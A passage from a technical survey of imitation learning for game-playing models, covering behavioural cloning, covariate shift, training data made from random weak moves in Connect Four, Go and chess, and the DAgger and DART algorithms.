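The 2024 result also seemed to weaken the case for collecting labels in states that the model itself reaches, as the algorithm DAgger does. Li and Zhang report that no interactive method can beat behavioural cloning in general when methods are compared by the number of labelled games they use. They therefore counted individual labels instead. Forty labels from one game tend to be closely related, so a designer might learn more from one label in each of 40 games.

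In their method, the model plays, and the expert labels a single state drawn at random from the game. With $N$ such labels, the guarantee is a shortfall of about $\mu T\log B/N$, where $\mu$ is the recovery cost $u$ expressed in lost score. If an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as a label from an ordinary expert game, cloning on the same budget has a guarantee of $RT\log B/(CN)$. The interactive method therefore has the better guarantee when

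$$C < \frac{R}{\mu}$$

If a 40-decision task is worth one point per decision and the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most two points, interactive labels are worth buying at up to 20 times the ordinary price. For a game solver, $C$ is close to 1, because the solver works equally well on any position. But if only the result counts and one move can turn a win into a loss, $\mu = R$, and the theorem gives the interactive method no advantage even at equal prices. The method may still have an advantage in practice, because $\mu$ is another worst-case figure and both formulas are upper bounds.

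Li and Zhang compared their method with cloning on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each. Their method matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. Foster, Block and Misra's experts could be cloned without a penalty for long horizons, but Li and Zhang's results suggest that cloning can still waste labels in such cases.

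### Experts the model cannot copy

The condition that the model can represent the expert is probably the most likely to fail. A small network may not be able to reproduce the moves a chess engine finds by searching millions of positions. A human expert may also choose a move based on things the board doesn't show, such as a plan or the time left on the clock.

Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case by comparing the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with that of the best policy the network could represent. For behavioural cloning with logarithmic loss, the ratio of the first to the second can grow in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constants, if the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.001, cloning could produce a policy with a squared distance of 0.04 when $T=40$.

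The loss itself is part of the cause. A policy that copies the expert perfectly in 99.9% of games but gives zero probability to an expert move in the rest receives an infinite penalty if that move appears in the data. Training therefore selects a policy that plays poorly everywhere but never rules out a move. In examples like this, the ratio has no upper limit. When every policy gives reasonable probabilities to all of the expert's moves, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the ratio at roughly $T\log W$, where $W$ is the largest factor by which the expert's probability for a move can exceed the model's. If the designer also knows the expert's probabilities, mixing a little of them into the model's during training removes the dependence on $W$, apart from logarithmic terms.

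Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step must incur the factor of $T$ on some problem, no matter how much data it has. Two features of the problem they construct make this result less worrying. The best policy's squared distance from the expert is $2^{-T}$, or about one part in a trillion for 40 decisions, so multiplying it by 40 does no practical harm. The problem also uses separate rules for each step. Their result for logarithmic loss is more concerning because it covers much larger mismatches.

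There is a method that avoids the factor, by comparing the probabilities that pairs of policies give to whole games. It requires an optimisation that is impractical for large networks. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a guarantee of the desirable kind, in which the shortfall is at most about

$$\min_{\pi} D(\pi,\pi^*) + \sqrt{\frac{\log (B/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between whole games. More games reduce the second term but not the first, which depends on the best policy available to the learner. So even an ideal algorithm can't copy an expert that its network can't represent.

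Abundant training data does not always help, as an example from robotics shows. For *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated tasks in which a scripted demonstrator moves a robot arm along smooth, randomly chosen curves, as a person might. The simulator can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so their models could train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. On two tasks, models that chose one action at a time from the current state still failed almost completely, while models that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better.

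Compounding error is one possible explanation, because a model that makes fewer separate decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. The other is that the demonstrator's next action depends on the curve it chose earlier, which can't be fully inferred from the current state. Park and Levine leave the question open, but they cite an experiment that counts against the first explanation. A model that acted at every step, using an older state, performed as well as one that committed to several actions. It made as many decisions as the failing models, so the number of decisions can't be the whole cause.

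The second explanation doesn't apply to a board game labelled by a solver, because the correct move depends only on the position. It might apply to human game records.

The same study suggests caution with $\varepsilon$, because on two tasks the models kept improving long after their loss on held-out demonstrations had begun to rise, and they performed much worse at the point where that loss was lowest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task. It says that every variant of behavioural cloning is limited by the lack of training on states that follow the policy's own errors. But it recommends checking coverage, the length of history, training choices and changes in conditions before blaming supervised learning itself for a failure. Theory since 2024 supports this advice.

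### Two causes of covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states a learner sees in training and those it meets in use. The shift discussed so far in this section comes from the learner's own errors. In a two-player game, the opponent can also cause it by playing worse than the opponents in the data.

The distinction matters because of the fourth premise, that the environment stays the same. The derivation of the quadratic bound relied on it when it assumed that a model which has made no mistake is still in a state the expert could have reached. Foster, Block and Misra's result relies on it as well, because the chance of a mistake in an expert game is informative only if the games in use resemble those in the data. To the learner, the opponent is part of the environment. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, show how to write this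 down. If the opponent plays a fixed policy $\nu$, choosing reply $b$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$, the learner effectively faces a one-player task in which action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} \nu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Changing $\nu$ changes the task. A guarantee that holds against one opponent therefore says nothing about another, however small its error term is.

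If a model has copied the expert perfectly, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the quadratic bound is zero. Suppose this model plays 40 moves in a game, and each of the opponent's replies has a 10% chance of being one that never occurs in the data. Only about 1.5% of games will have no unfamiliar replies. If we again assume the worst, that the model plays badly in every position after the first unfamiliar reply, it will make about 30 bad moves per game on average. Adding back the 1% error rate raises this only to 31. Nearly all of the risk comes from the opponent's replies, and reducing $\varepsilon$ will not remove it.

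Real models do better than this worst case because they generalise, as the chess results showed. But the risk is real, since the false rules in the counter game fitted the expert's moves perfectly and still failed once the opponent varied its play.

Freihaut and colleagues prove a related result about how much an opponent could gain by exploiting policies cloned from expert games. The experts play at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. For any algorithm that learns only from recorded games, they construct a game in which the opponent's gain remains large, even if the algorithm has unlimited data and knows the rules. Because the experts never enter part of this game, the model can't learn from their play what to do there, and an opponent can profit by steering it into that part. When they tested behavioural cloning on such a game,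 it failed as predicted.

This opponent looks for the model's weaknesses, while a weak one reaches positions unfamiliar to the model only by accident and may not know how to exploit them. The theorem shows that a model trained on unlimited expert data can still have a serious weakness, but it doesn't show how much the model will lose to a beginner. Against a beginner, the model's mistakes may usually lead to a missed win instead of a loss.

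Cloning should work well if each expert's policy is the only best reply to the other's, because with enough data an opponent that plays the best reply will stay within the recorded positions. A beginner doesn't play the best reply, so this reasoning doesn't apply to the positions a beginner will produce.

Generalisation can narrow the gap, and theory can measure the effect. The earlier coverage coefficient treats each state separately. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* replaces it with one based on *features*, numbers that describe a state, for models that depend on those features in a particular mathematical form. The new coefficient is never larger than the old one, because experience in one state can now count towards another with similar features. In the counter game, suppose the features are four yes-or-no flags for the remainder after dividing the pile by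 four, which are ideal for this game. The winner's record includes a pile of 21, with remainder one, so it now also covers five of the ten missing sizes, namely 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1. The other five, 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2, are still missing because the record contains no pile with remainder two.

A designer can measure the effects of the model's own errors and of a weaker opponent separately. In the first test, the model plays against the same kind of opponent as in the data. In the second, the expert plays against the weaker opponent, and the designer records which move the model would have made at each of the expert's turns. The model's mistakes never enter this second game, so any rise in its error rate must come from the positions that the opponent's play produced. If the error rate rises only in the second test, more games between experts are unlikely to help, and the data need games in which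 the opponent plays badly.

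## Weak moves before the position, the best move as its label

Games with bad play are easy to generate because the bad moves can be chosen at random. The remedy uses only the positions from those games, and an expert labels each position with the best move.

### The procedure

1. Choose a behaviour policy that plays badly some of the time, for one player or both.
2. Play a game with it, or part of one.
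3. Take one or more positions from the game.
4. Ask the labelling expert for the best move in each.
5. Store each position with its label.
6. After enough games, remove duplicate positions and divide the data by game into training, validation and test sets.

In the counter game, suppose the behaviour policy faces 18 and blunders by taking three, leaving the opponent with 15. The procedure stores "18, take two" and "15, take three". Both labels are correct, and the blunder affects the data only by making 15 the next position.

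Training is then ordinary behavioural cloning. Write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy, $d_\beta$ for its state distribution and $\pi^*(s)$ for the expert's move in position $s$. The model looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta}\left[-\ln \pi_\theta(\pi^*(s)\mid s)\right]$$

In an ordinary record of expert play, $\beta$ is the expert. Changing $\beta$ changes which positions appear and how often, but for a model that sees only the board, the correct move in each position stays the same.

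Dividing the data by game keeps neighbouring positions, which differ by a single move, from being split between the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could score well by remembering near-copies. On the chess-puzzle data of Razlighi and colleagues, a program that reused the move from the most similar training position was right 52.9% of the time when at most four of the 64 squares differed, but only 8.7% of the time when 13 to 16 did. They had already divided the puzzles by game, so these near-copies came from different games. Identical positions can also appear in different games, so duplicates must be removed across the sets as well as within each one.

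Removing duplicate positions gives late and unusual positions more weight in training than they have in actual play. The starting position, for example, occurs in every game but is counted only once after duplicates are removed.

### Ways to weaken the play

The simplest behaviour policy makes its first few moves at random and then plays well. Each game gets a different start, but all the mistakes fall at the beginning. In the counter game, if each player makes one random move and two experts then finish, piles of 18 and 17 now appear. But the experts quickly return to the old sequence of 16, 15, 12, 11 and so on, and the other eight missing sizes stay missing. In chess and Go, a strange opening can affect the board for the whole game. Even there, a position 30 moves later shows how good players handle a strange start, and it is seldom one where somebody has just given away a piece.

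A policy can instead play a random legal move with a fixed probability $p$ on each turn, which spreads the mistakes over the whole game. After the first move, a share $p$ of positions come directly after a random move, but a smaller share come directly after a real mistake, because a random move may happen to be good. In one Connect Four position that Razlighi and colleagues show, six of the seven columns keep the win. Random moves tend to do more harm in chess, where a typical position has around 30 legal moves and many of them are worse than anything a club player would consider.

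For subtler mistakes, the policy can choose among an engine's better moves. Engines have a mode, usually called MultiPV, that lists several good moves with their scores. One common rule picks move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{v_i/100}$, where $v_i$ is its score in hundredths of a pawn. If three candidates score 0, −50 and −200, the policy picks them 57%, 35% and 8% of the time. A data generator for Stockfish discussed in *nnue-gui 1.0 released* has one option to pick at random from this list and another to limit how much worse than the best move the choice may be. The chess program Fairy-Max adds a random number to each move's score, which has a similar effect. Its developer explains in *Polyglot Opening Book of Random Moves* (2023) that he capped this number at half a pawn so that the program wouldn't throw away material. He adds that with an enormous cap it would play purely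 at random.

These caps produce varied, sensible games. If the model will face opponents who give away queens, though, they leave out much the same positions as expert records do, so the designer has to loosen the cap or mix in some cruder play.

The weak moves can also come from an engine with a limit on how many positions it examines before each move. With a limit of one, it plays almost at random, and as the limit rises, its mistakes become harder to punish. Engines are usually deterministic, so two copies with the same limit would play the same game every time unless the designer adds some randomness.

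Games by human amateurs, like those in the Lichess data of Ruoss and colleagues, already contain the kinds of mistakes people make. But the designer can't choose the mistakes. A collection of games by strong amateurs contains few beginner's blunders, and the designer can't add more by changing a setting.

### A Connect Four dataset

The clearest example of the whole procedure is the Connect Four data that Razlighi and colleagues built for their image-generating model. Their program played against itself and gave each player one of six probabilities of making a random move: 0, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% or 50%. On all other turns, the player chose either a best move or one that kept the value of the position (win, draw or loss). Pascal Pons's exact solver supplied the labels.

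Those six values average 20%. If they are equally likely and each player gets its own, about 12% of games reach the twentieth disc without a random move, compared with about 1% if every player used 20%. The mixture therefore includes a fair number of nearly perfect games as well as some in which half the moves are random.

They kept only *critical* positions, in which the columns do not all have the same value, so at least one move is a mistake. The final dataset had 200,000 positions for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They counted mirror images as duplicates and took at most one position per game for each evaluation set.

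Because the filter keeps only critical positions, the program needs its random moves to produce any training examples for the second player. Connect Four is a win for the first player. If that player never makes a mistake, the second player is losing at every turn, whichever column they choose, so none of the second player's positions is critical. Every training example with the second player to move must therefore come from a game in which the first player had already made a mistake, and the program makes mistakes only through its random moves.

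The main test used 1,000 additional positions in which neither side could win immediately. Of these, 936 were won for the player to move, and the other 64 must have been draws, because a lost position is never critical. A move passed if it kept the win or the draw. The baseline was a one-move heuristic that wins if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate win by the opponent, and otherwise plays the most central open column. Only the last rule applies in these positions.

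The image model turns noise into a picture of the board with the move marked on it, usually in 20 steps. A second model generates a short video of the moves to come. For both, stopping after one step and reading off the strongest mark gave better moves than letting the picture finish:

| Player | Kept the win or draw |
|---|---|
| One-move heuristic | 60.4% |
| Video model, all steps | 64.5% |
| Image model, all steps | 67.5% |
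| Video model, one step | 72.0% |
| Image model, one step | 76.4% |
| Image model trained only for the one-step reading | 83.5% |

In won positions, the one-step version of the image model was 14 to 21 points ahead of the heuristic whether the forced win was a few moves away or more than eleven, so its lead didn't come only from short tactics. It also learned where a disc lands without being told, drawing the disc in the correct row in all but one of the 2,000 ordinary test positions.

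Keeping the win in 76.4% of hard positions is modest play. If results were independent from one position to the next, a player with that rate would keep the win through five hard positions in a row about a quarter of the time.

None of this shows that the random moves helped the model play better. Showing that would take an ablation, meaning a second model trained with the same solver and the same number of positions but on games without random moves. Without one, the score could be due as much to the solver's labels, the filter or the pretrained image model. The table shows that other choices matter too, since the image model's score ranges from 67.5% to 83.5% with the same training positions, depending only on how it was trained and read. The test positions also came from the same kind of partly random game as the training data, so the results are little evidence of how the model would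 do against a different sort of opponent.

### Amateur positions with KataGo's moves

Razlighi and colleagues built their Go training sets from games between strong amateurs, ranked about 6 or 7 dan, and added no random moves. They took the games from the archive of the Go server KGS and sampled positions from the middle of each one. They labeled each position with the move that KataGo, a leading Go program, examined most in its search. The larger of the two sets has a million positions from 91,253 games.

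The amateur's move matched KataGo's choice in 39.5% of positions, so relabelling changed the label in about six positions out of ten. Not all of the replaced moves were mistakes. KataGo's own network, choosing without search, disagrees with the searched choice in 26% of positions, and many of the disagreements in both comparisons are probably between moves of nearly equal value.

AlphaGo's first network learned from games on the same server, but its labels were the moves the players chose. Silver (2016) describes training it on 28.4 million positions from games by players of 6 to 9 dan. The network matched the human move on about 55% of unseen positions. If the two samples of players are alike, a network that copied such players perfectly would agree with KataGo only about 40% of the time. Relabelling the positions with KataGo's moves removes that limit, but a model may still fall well short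 of it. The image model matched KataGo's move on 31.1% of test positions, which is far above the 1.7% for reusing the move from the most similar training position but below the amateurs' own rate.

The dataset also covers only a narrow range of weak play. Players of this strength rarely blunder as beginners do, and the designers filtered out positions whose outcome was already clear, as it often is in Go after a big blunder.

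### When every move has the same value

After enough bad moves, a position may be so one-sided that every legal move wins, or every legal move loses. A solver that reports only wins, draws and losses then cannot identify a best move. Weak play makes this problem more common, and the Connect Four and Go filters both deal with it.

Suppose three moves are equally good and the labelling program picks among them at random. A perfect model should give each a probability of one third, and its average penalty will be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. This penalty looks like error, although the model has nothing left to learn about the position. Similarly, a test that accepts only the stored label counts equally good moves as wrong. Razlighi and colleagues avoided this in Connect Four by accepting any best column.

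A fixed tie-break rule, such as preferring the fastest win or the slowest loss, makes the labels consistent but does not settle every case. In the counter game, every move from 16 loses equally fast. In chess endgames, programs may count moves to checkmate or moves to the next capture, and the two counts can favour different moves. The slowest loss is also not always the best choice in practice, because a move that sets a fallible opponent a difficult problem may save more games than one that delays defeat by a few turns.

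Dropping the decided positions is simpler, but how much this weakens the model depends on the game. In Connect Four, positions in which every column wins can be dropped. Any legal move keeps the win and the board fills up after at most 42 discs, so a model that plays correctly in the critical positions will still win. In chess, a player with a queen against a bare king can keep making moves that preserve the theoretical win without ever giving checkmate, until the repetition rule or the fifty-move rule ends the game as a draw. Won chess positions should therefore stay in the data, labelled with moves that make progress toward checkmate. Lost ones matter only if the model's opponents might make mistakes that let it recover.

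### Random openings in chess-engine training

Chess programmers have been putting random moves into training games for years, but mostly to train networks that evaluate positions rather than predict moves. Many engines now use a small network of this kind, called an NNUE, and run it many thousands of times during a search. Each training position is labeled with a score or the result of the game.

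Discussions on TalkChess, a forum for chess engine programmers, give a good idea of normal practice. A typical recipe starts each game with a few random plies (a ply is one player's turn) and then lets the engine play itself with a shallow search. In 2021, Connor McMonigle told Apostol in *NNUE training set generation* that the usual approach was four random plies followed by self-play at a fixed search depth. He added that part of Stockfish's own training data came from games of this type. Other developers use more random moves. Replies to Marshall in *Generating original training data* suggest seven or eight, or 10 to 12 with only the later positions saved.

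The developers want variety, and some of them want bad positions in particular. In *Generating your own datasets* (2023), a programmer who posts as Witek describes starting games from shuffled back rows followed by 4 to 12 random moves, partly so that the data include openings that are completely won or lost. He doesn't worry much about the quality of play afterwards, and reports that top engines get their best results from training games played with very short searches. In *Best practices for NNUE training data generation*, a 2024 discussion started by Kelsey, Jonathan Rosenthal wrote that there is direct evidence against the assumption that stronger play makes better training data, but he didn't say what the evidence was.

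Apostol had asked whether entirely random games would work, since they are quick to generate. McMonigle had heard that a developer of the engine Koivisto tried training on random positions and got poor results. His explanation was that such positions are often so one-sided that an engine's search abandons them almost at once, so judging them precisely is wasted effort. The result is second-hand, and the explanation applies to engines that search.

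Random moves in the middle of a game cause trouble for labels based on results. jdart, in *question about gensfen*, noticed in 2020 that a Stockfish data generator inserted occasional random moves and then gave every position in the game the same final result. If White is winning on move 20, blunders at random on move 25 and loses, the position from move 20 goes into the data as a loss. Others in the thread had met the problem and suggested ways around it:

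- Joost Buijs, who was building a draughts program, first generated positions from quick randomised games. He then played a new game from each one without any randomness and used that result as the label. He found the relabelling extremely slow.
- A developer posting as syzygy proposed keeping all the random moves early and discarding every position up to the last of them.
- Daniel Shawul preferred to choose early moves in proportion to their scores, so that no single random move does much damage.

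Shawul also argued for including some bad games at every stage of training, because without them, he wrote, a network forgets basic things such as what the pieces are worth. He had also seen a single random move affect results. A bug once gave Black one fewer random move than White, and Black won more often. After the fix, White won 54% of the games.

All of this comes from practical experience, with few controlled comparisons, and the networks do a different job from a model that copies moves. Some of it still applies to such a model, which also needs positions that good play never reaches. Spoiled results are no longer a problem, because a solver's best move in a position doesn't depend on what happened later in the game. A designer with a solver or engine can therefore insert random moves anywhere and keep the positions before and after them.

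Some of the filters should not carry over. Witek removes positions where the side to move is in check, where the move played was a capture, or where one side is ahead by more than about 20 pawns. An engine's network can do without checks and captures because the engine's search works through them, but a model that picks a move in one step has no search. When an opponent leaves a queen hanging, the right move is usually a capture, and these filters would remove those examples from the dataset.

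### AlphaGo's one random move

AlphaGo's designers also mixed random and strong play, and they arranged each game so that the random move couldn't spoil the label. The data trained its *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. As Silver describes it, the program first drew a number $U$ between 1 and 450 for each game. A network trained on human games played the first $U-1$ moves, and the program then picked move $U$ uniformly at random from the legal moves. A stronger network, improved by playing against itself, finished the game for both sides.

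From each game, the program stored only the position straight after the random move and the game's final result. If $U$ was 100, it kept the position just before move 101. The stronger network played every move from then on, so the result was an unbiased sample of how that network would fare from that position. The random move and the weaker early play were meant to make the positions more diverse. Each example required a whole game, and the dataset has more than 30 million examples.

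The designers also stored only one position per game to keep the network from overfitting, since positions from the same game look alike and share a result. There is less reason for this limit when the labels are moves, because neighbouring positions in a game often have different best moves.

The games used to train AlphaGo's value network had to be played to the end because each position was labelled with the game's winner. A move-copying dataset doesn't require finished games, since an expert can label each position with the best move immediately.

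### Copying the weak players

Suppose the designer has no solver and uses the players' own moves as labels, including the weak ones. In a Connect Four position with seven open columns and one best move, a player who moves at random half the time and otherwise plays the best move will choose it with probability $0.5 + 0.5/7$, or about 57%. A model that copied this player exactly would make a mistake in that position about 43% of the time.

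If the model always plays the move it gives the highest probability, though, it plays perfectly, because the random choices spread evenly over the columns and the best move stands out. With enough data, evenly spread noise in the labels can therefore cancel out. But human mistakes don't spread evenly, and when most weak players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely move.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, built a method on the assumption of even noise. They model demonstrator $i$ as

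$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{A}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise in state $s$. This is the same formula as for a behaviour policy that moves at random with probability $1-\rho$, and the method works it backwards. From records of who did what, it estimates both the experts' policy and everyone's expertise, so a weak demonstrator's moves count for less. Applied to chess endgames by Lichess players in five rating groups, it put the groups in the right order, although it had no access to the ratings.

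They also tested it in a small grid world where the learner must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. With nine nearly random demonstrators and one good one, behavioural cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 and the new method 0.91. More surprisingly, plain cloning earned 0.63 from ten demonstrators who were all 99% expert, but 0.80 from ten whose expertise ranged from 5% to 95%. The weaker group may have visited more kinds of state, and this wider coverage may have outweighed some bad labels. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and in an easier grid world cloning scored 0.97 with both groups.

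The theory behind the method assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state. The method deals with bad labels, but the designer still has to find a source of unusual positions.

### Leaving weak players out

Other researchers discard weak play. Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, trained a network to summarise each player's style as a short list of numbers. From those numbers they estimated how random the player's moves were and, using the results of 5% of the games, how heavily opponents beat that style. They then kept only the games that looked best.

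In Connect Four the demonstrators were programs saved at different stages of training, so some were much weaker than others. The score was wins minus losses, divided by games, against the demonstrator the model did worst against. Behavioural cloning on all the data scored −0.353. Filtering by randomness raised this to 0.255, and filtering by how heavily opponents won raised it to 0.471. Without draws, a rise from −0.353 to 0.471 would mean winning about 74% of games instead of about 32%.

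This is evidence against weak play in training data when the labels are the players' own moves. But a filter removes a weak player's positions and labels together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them did the harm. The missing comparison would keep all the positions and replace the labels with a solver's, which takes little compute in Connect Four. Lei and colleagues were studying the case where there are only recorded games and no expert to ask, and a filter makes good sense there. Performance commonly fell when they went from the best 10% of the data to the best 5%, which they attribute to the smaller dataset.

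### Listing every position

In a small enough game, the designer can skip the behaviour policy and label every position that legal moves can reach. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 such positions, counting the empty board and finished games. Nagar and Tan (*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, 2026) followed every legal line of play from the empty board and found the best moves by exhaustive search. The resulting data includes the positions that good players avoid. This approach is impractical for Connect Four, where a training set of 200,000 positions would contain only about one in every 23 million possible positions.

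Even with a complete list, the designer has to decide what to hold back for testing. Most tic-tac-toe positions have up to seven other versions that are rotations or reflections of the same board, so a random split puts versions of most test positions into training. Nagar and Tan tried a random split and one that kept all versions of a position together, and their models learned at nearly the same rate on both. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only about 57% of the time, which suggests that they weren't making much use of the symmetry.

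Those models were small language models. Supervised training on the labels failed because the models repeated the prompt instead of answering. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for choosing a best move worked better, but they still found one in only 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The random split had put 80% of all legal positions into training.

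## Training on the learner's own mistakes

Random moves produce a wide range of positions, but a trained model's mistakes are seldom random. For example, a chess model may never give away its queen but still misplay most rook endings. Random moves would then add many positions with a newly lost queen to the dataset, but few of the rook endings the model needs. A more direct method is to let the model play and ask the expert for the right move in the positions it reaches.

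### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert's play and train a first policy on it by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the newest policy play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
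5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then test all the policies and keep the best.

As with random weak moves, only the expert's action becomes a label, but the behaviour policy now changes every round. Once the learner stops making a mistake, its games stop producing the positions that followed from it, and they reveal other weaknesses. The old pairs of positions and expert actions stay in the data so that the learner doesn't forget them.

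The expert can also make some of the moves during collection. In round $i$, it chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner chooses the rest. The simplest version sets $\beta_1$ to 1 and every later $\beta_i$ to 0.

The positions DAgger collects still depend on the opponent. Suppose that in the counter game the first policy follows the false rule of taking three counters from every pile except 21. If it moves first against the expert, it always makes the move the expert would make, so DAgger collects the same six pairs in every round. If it plays a copy of itself, the second player takes three from 20, and the piles that follow are 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2. The correct moves at 17, 14, 5 and 2 all contradict the rule, so a single game exposes it. DAgger finds the positions that the learner's own errors lead to, but to cover those that a weak opponent's errors lead to, the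 designer has to include such an opponent in the collection games.

### What the guarantee says

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well on the states it reaches itself as the best single policy could do on all the states collected. If the expert can also recover from mistakes with little harm to its performance, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

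The proof treats each round as a test in which the learner commits to a policy and is then scored on the states that policy's play produces. Training on everything collected so far is a known strategy for such repeated tests. Its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight, even though the states change each round. The best of the learner's policies can't be worse than their average, so at least one must do well on the states its own play produces.

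The guarantee has several conditions:

- It compares the learner with the best policy available. If no policy can fit the collected states, the result may still be poor.
- It assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Simple linear models can meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't.
- The expert's share of the moves must shrink towards zero over the rounds.
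- With only a few games per round, the basic version of the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of the horizon.

The experiments used far fewer rounds than that and still worked.

### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. The track floats in space, and performance was measured by the number of times the kart fell off per lap. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

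Behavioural cloning did not improve with more of the expert's laps, which were all much alike and seldom showed how to get back to the middle of the track. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only a description of the screen and used four linear classifiers, one for each button. Each of the 20 training rounds collected 5,000 labelled examples. The score was the average distance Mario travelled through randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

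Cloning stagnated here too. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its data had no examples of Mario pressed against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck in that position. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump free. The simplest version of DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980.

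These results strongly support the central idea, because adding labels on the learner's states helped and adding more expert data did not. But the learners were linear and were unlikely to be able to copy their experts exactly. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) made the same comparison in a grid world and on a real robot that separates objects. It found that labelling the learner's states can be better for simple models, but that ordinary demonstrations may work as well for expressive models, such as deep networks, given enough data.

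### When all errors count the same

DAgger trains the learner to agree with the expert, and every disagreement counts equally, however serious its consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost perfectly.

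Something similar can happen in Connect Four. A model that blunders early spends the rest of the game in positions where every column loses. If the score accepts any best move, none of its later moves count as errors, so blundering sooner lowers its error rate. The 2014 paper argues for taking each error's long-term effect into account. With an exact solver, the designer can do this by penalizing moves that throw away a win and ignoring choices between equally good moves.

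### DART: fitting the noise to the learner

DAgger puts the learner in control while it is still bad at the task. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) leaves the expert in control and uses *noise injection*, in which the robot executes a randomly altered version of the expert's action and the expert then has to correct the result. The label is the action the expert intended.

DART chooses how much noise to use based on the learner's errors. It collects some demonstrations, trains a learner, and measures how far the learner's actions differ from the expert's on demonstrations held out of training. It then sets the noise to match those differences, collects more demonstrations, and trains again on all of them. With continuous actions, the noise matches the direction of the errors as well as their size. If a robot arm tends to drift left and right but seldom up and down, the noise also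 moves it mostly left and right.

For discrete moves, the formula is simple. Suppose that there are $K$ possible moves and the noise replaces the expert's move with probability $\epsilon$, choosing evenly among the other $K-1$. If the learner disagrees with the expert on $J$ of $T$ decisions, the log-probability that the noisy expert would make all the learner's choices is

$$J\ln\frac{\epsilon}{K-1} + (T-J)\ln(1-\epsilon)$$

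This is largest at $\epsilon = J/T$, the share of moves on which they disagree. If a Connect Four model differs from the solver on 2 of 20 moves, the noise should be 10%, so each of the other six columns has a 1 in 60 chance of being played.

This version matches how often the learner errs but not which mistakes it makes. A designer could match the mistakes too by playing the learner's own move on some turns, as DAgger does when $\beta$ is above zero. For games, it would also make sense to count a disagreement with the expert as an error only when the learner's move is worse.

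Matching the noise to the learner has a theoretical basis. Laskey and colleagues bound the gap between the learner's total loss on the noisy demonstrations and on its own states by

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how unlikely the learner's whole runs would be under the noisy expert. Without noise, $D$ is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never would. Noise that allows every action makes it finite. Their proof that noise is better than none rests on this difference between finite and infinite, so it doesn't say how much noise helps. The bound also becomes uninformative once $D$ reaches 2, because the gap can't exceed $T$ anyway.

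The method is also partly circular, because the ideal noise matches the errors of the final learner, which doesn't exist until the data has been collected. DART uses the current learner as a stand-in and lets the designer scale the noise up or down to match a guess at the final learner's error.

### What DART achieved

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated robots that learn to move forward, with a trained neural network as the expert. The learner had the same network design but received only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while cloning fell short on two, Walker and Humanoid. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction, without fitting it to the learner, gave poor results.

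Four people also taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person first gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more with each method. Success rates were 49% for cloning, 79% for DART with the expected error set at three times the measured level, and 72% at six times. The extra noise may have made the task too hard for the demonstrators. With only four people, the difference between 79% and 72% is weak evidence about the best setting, but the gain over cloning is large.

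Laskey and colleagues also state that noise should bring no improvement if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. The same condition limits the benefit of DAgger.

### Effort, safety and retraining

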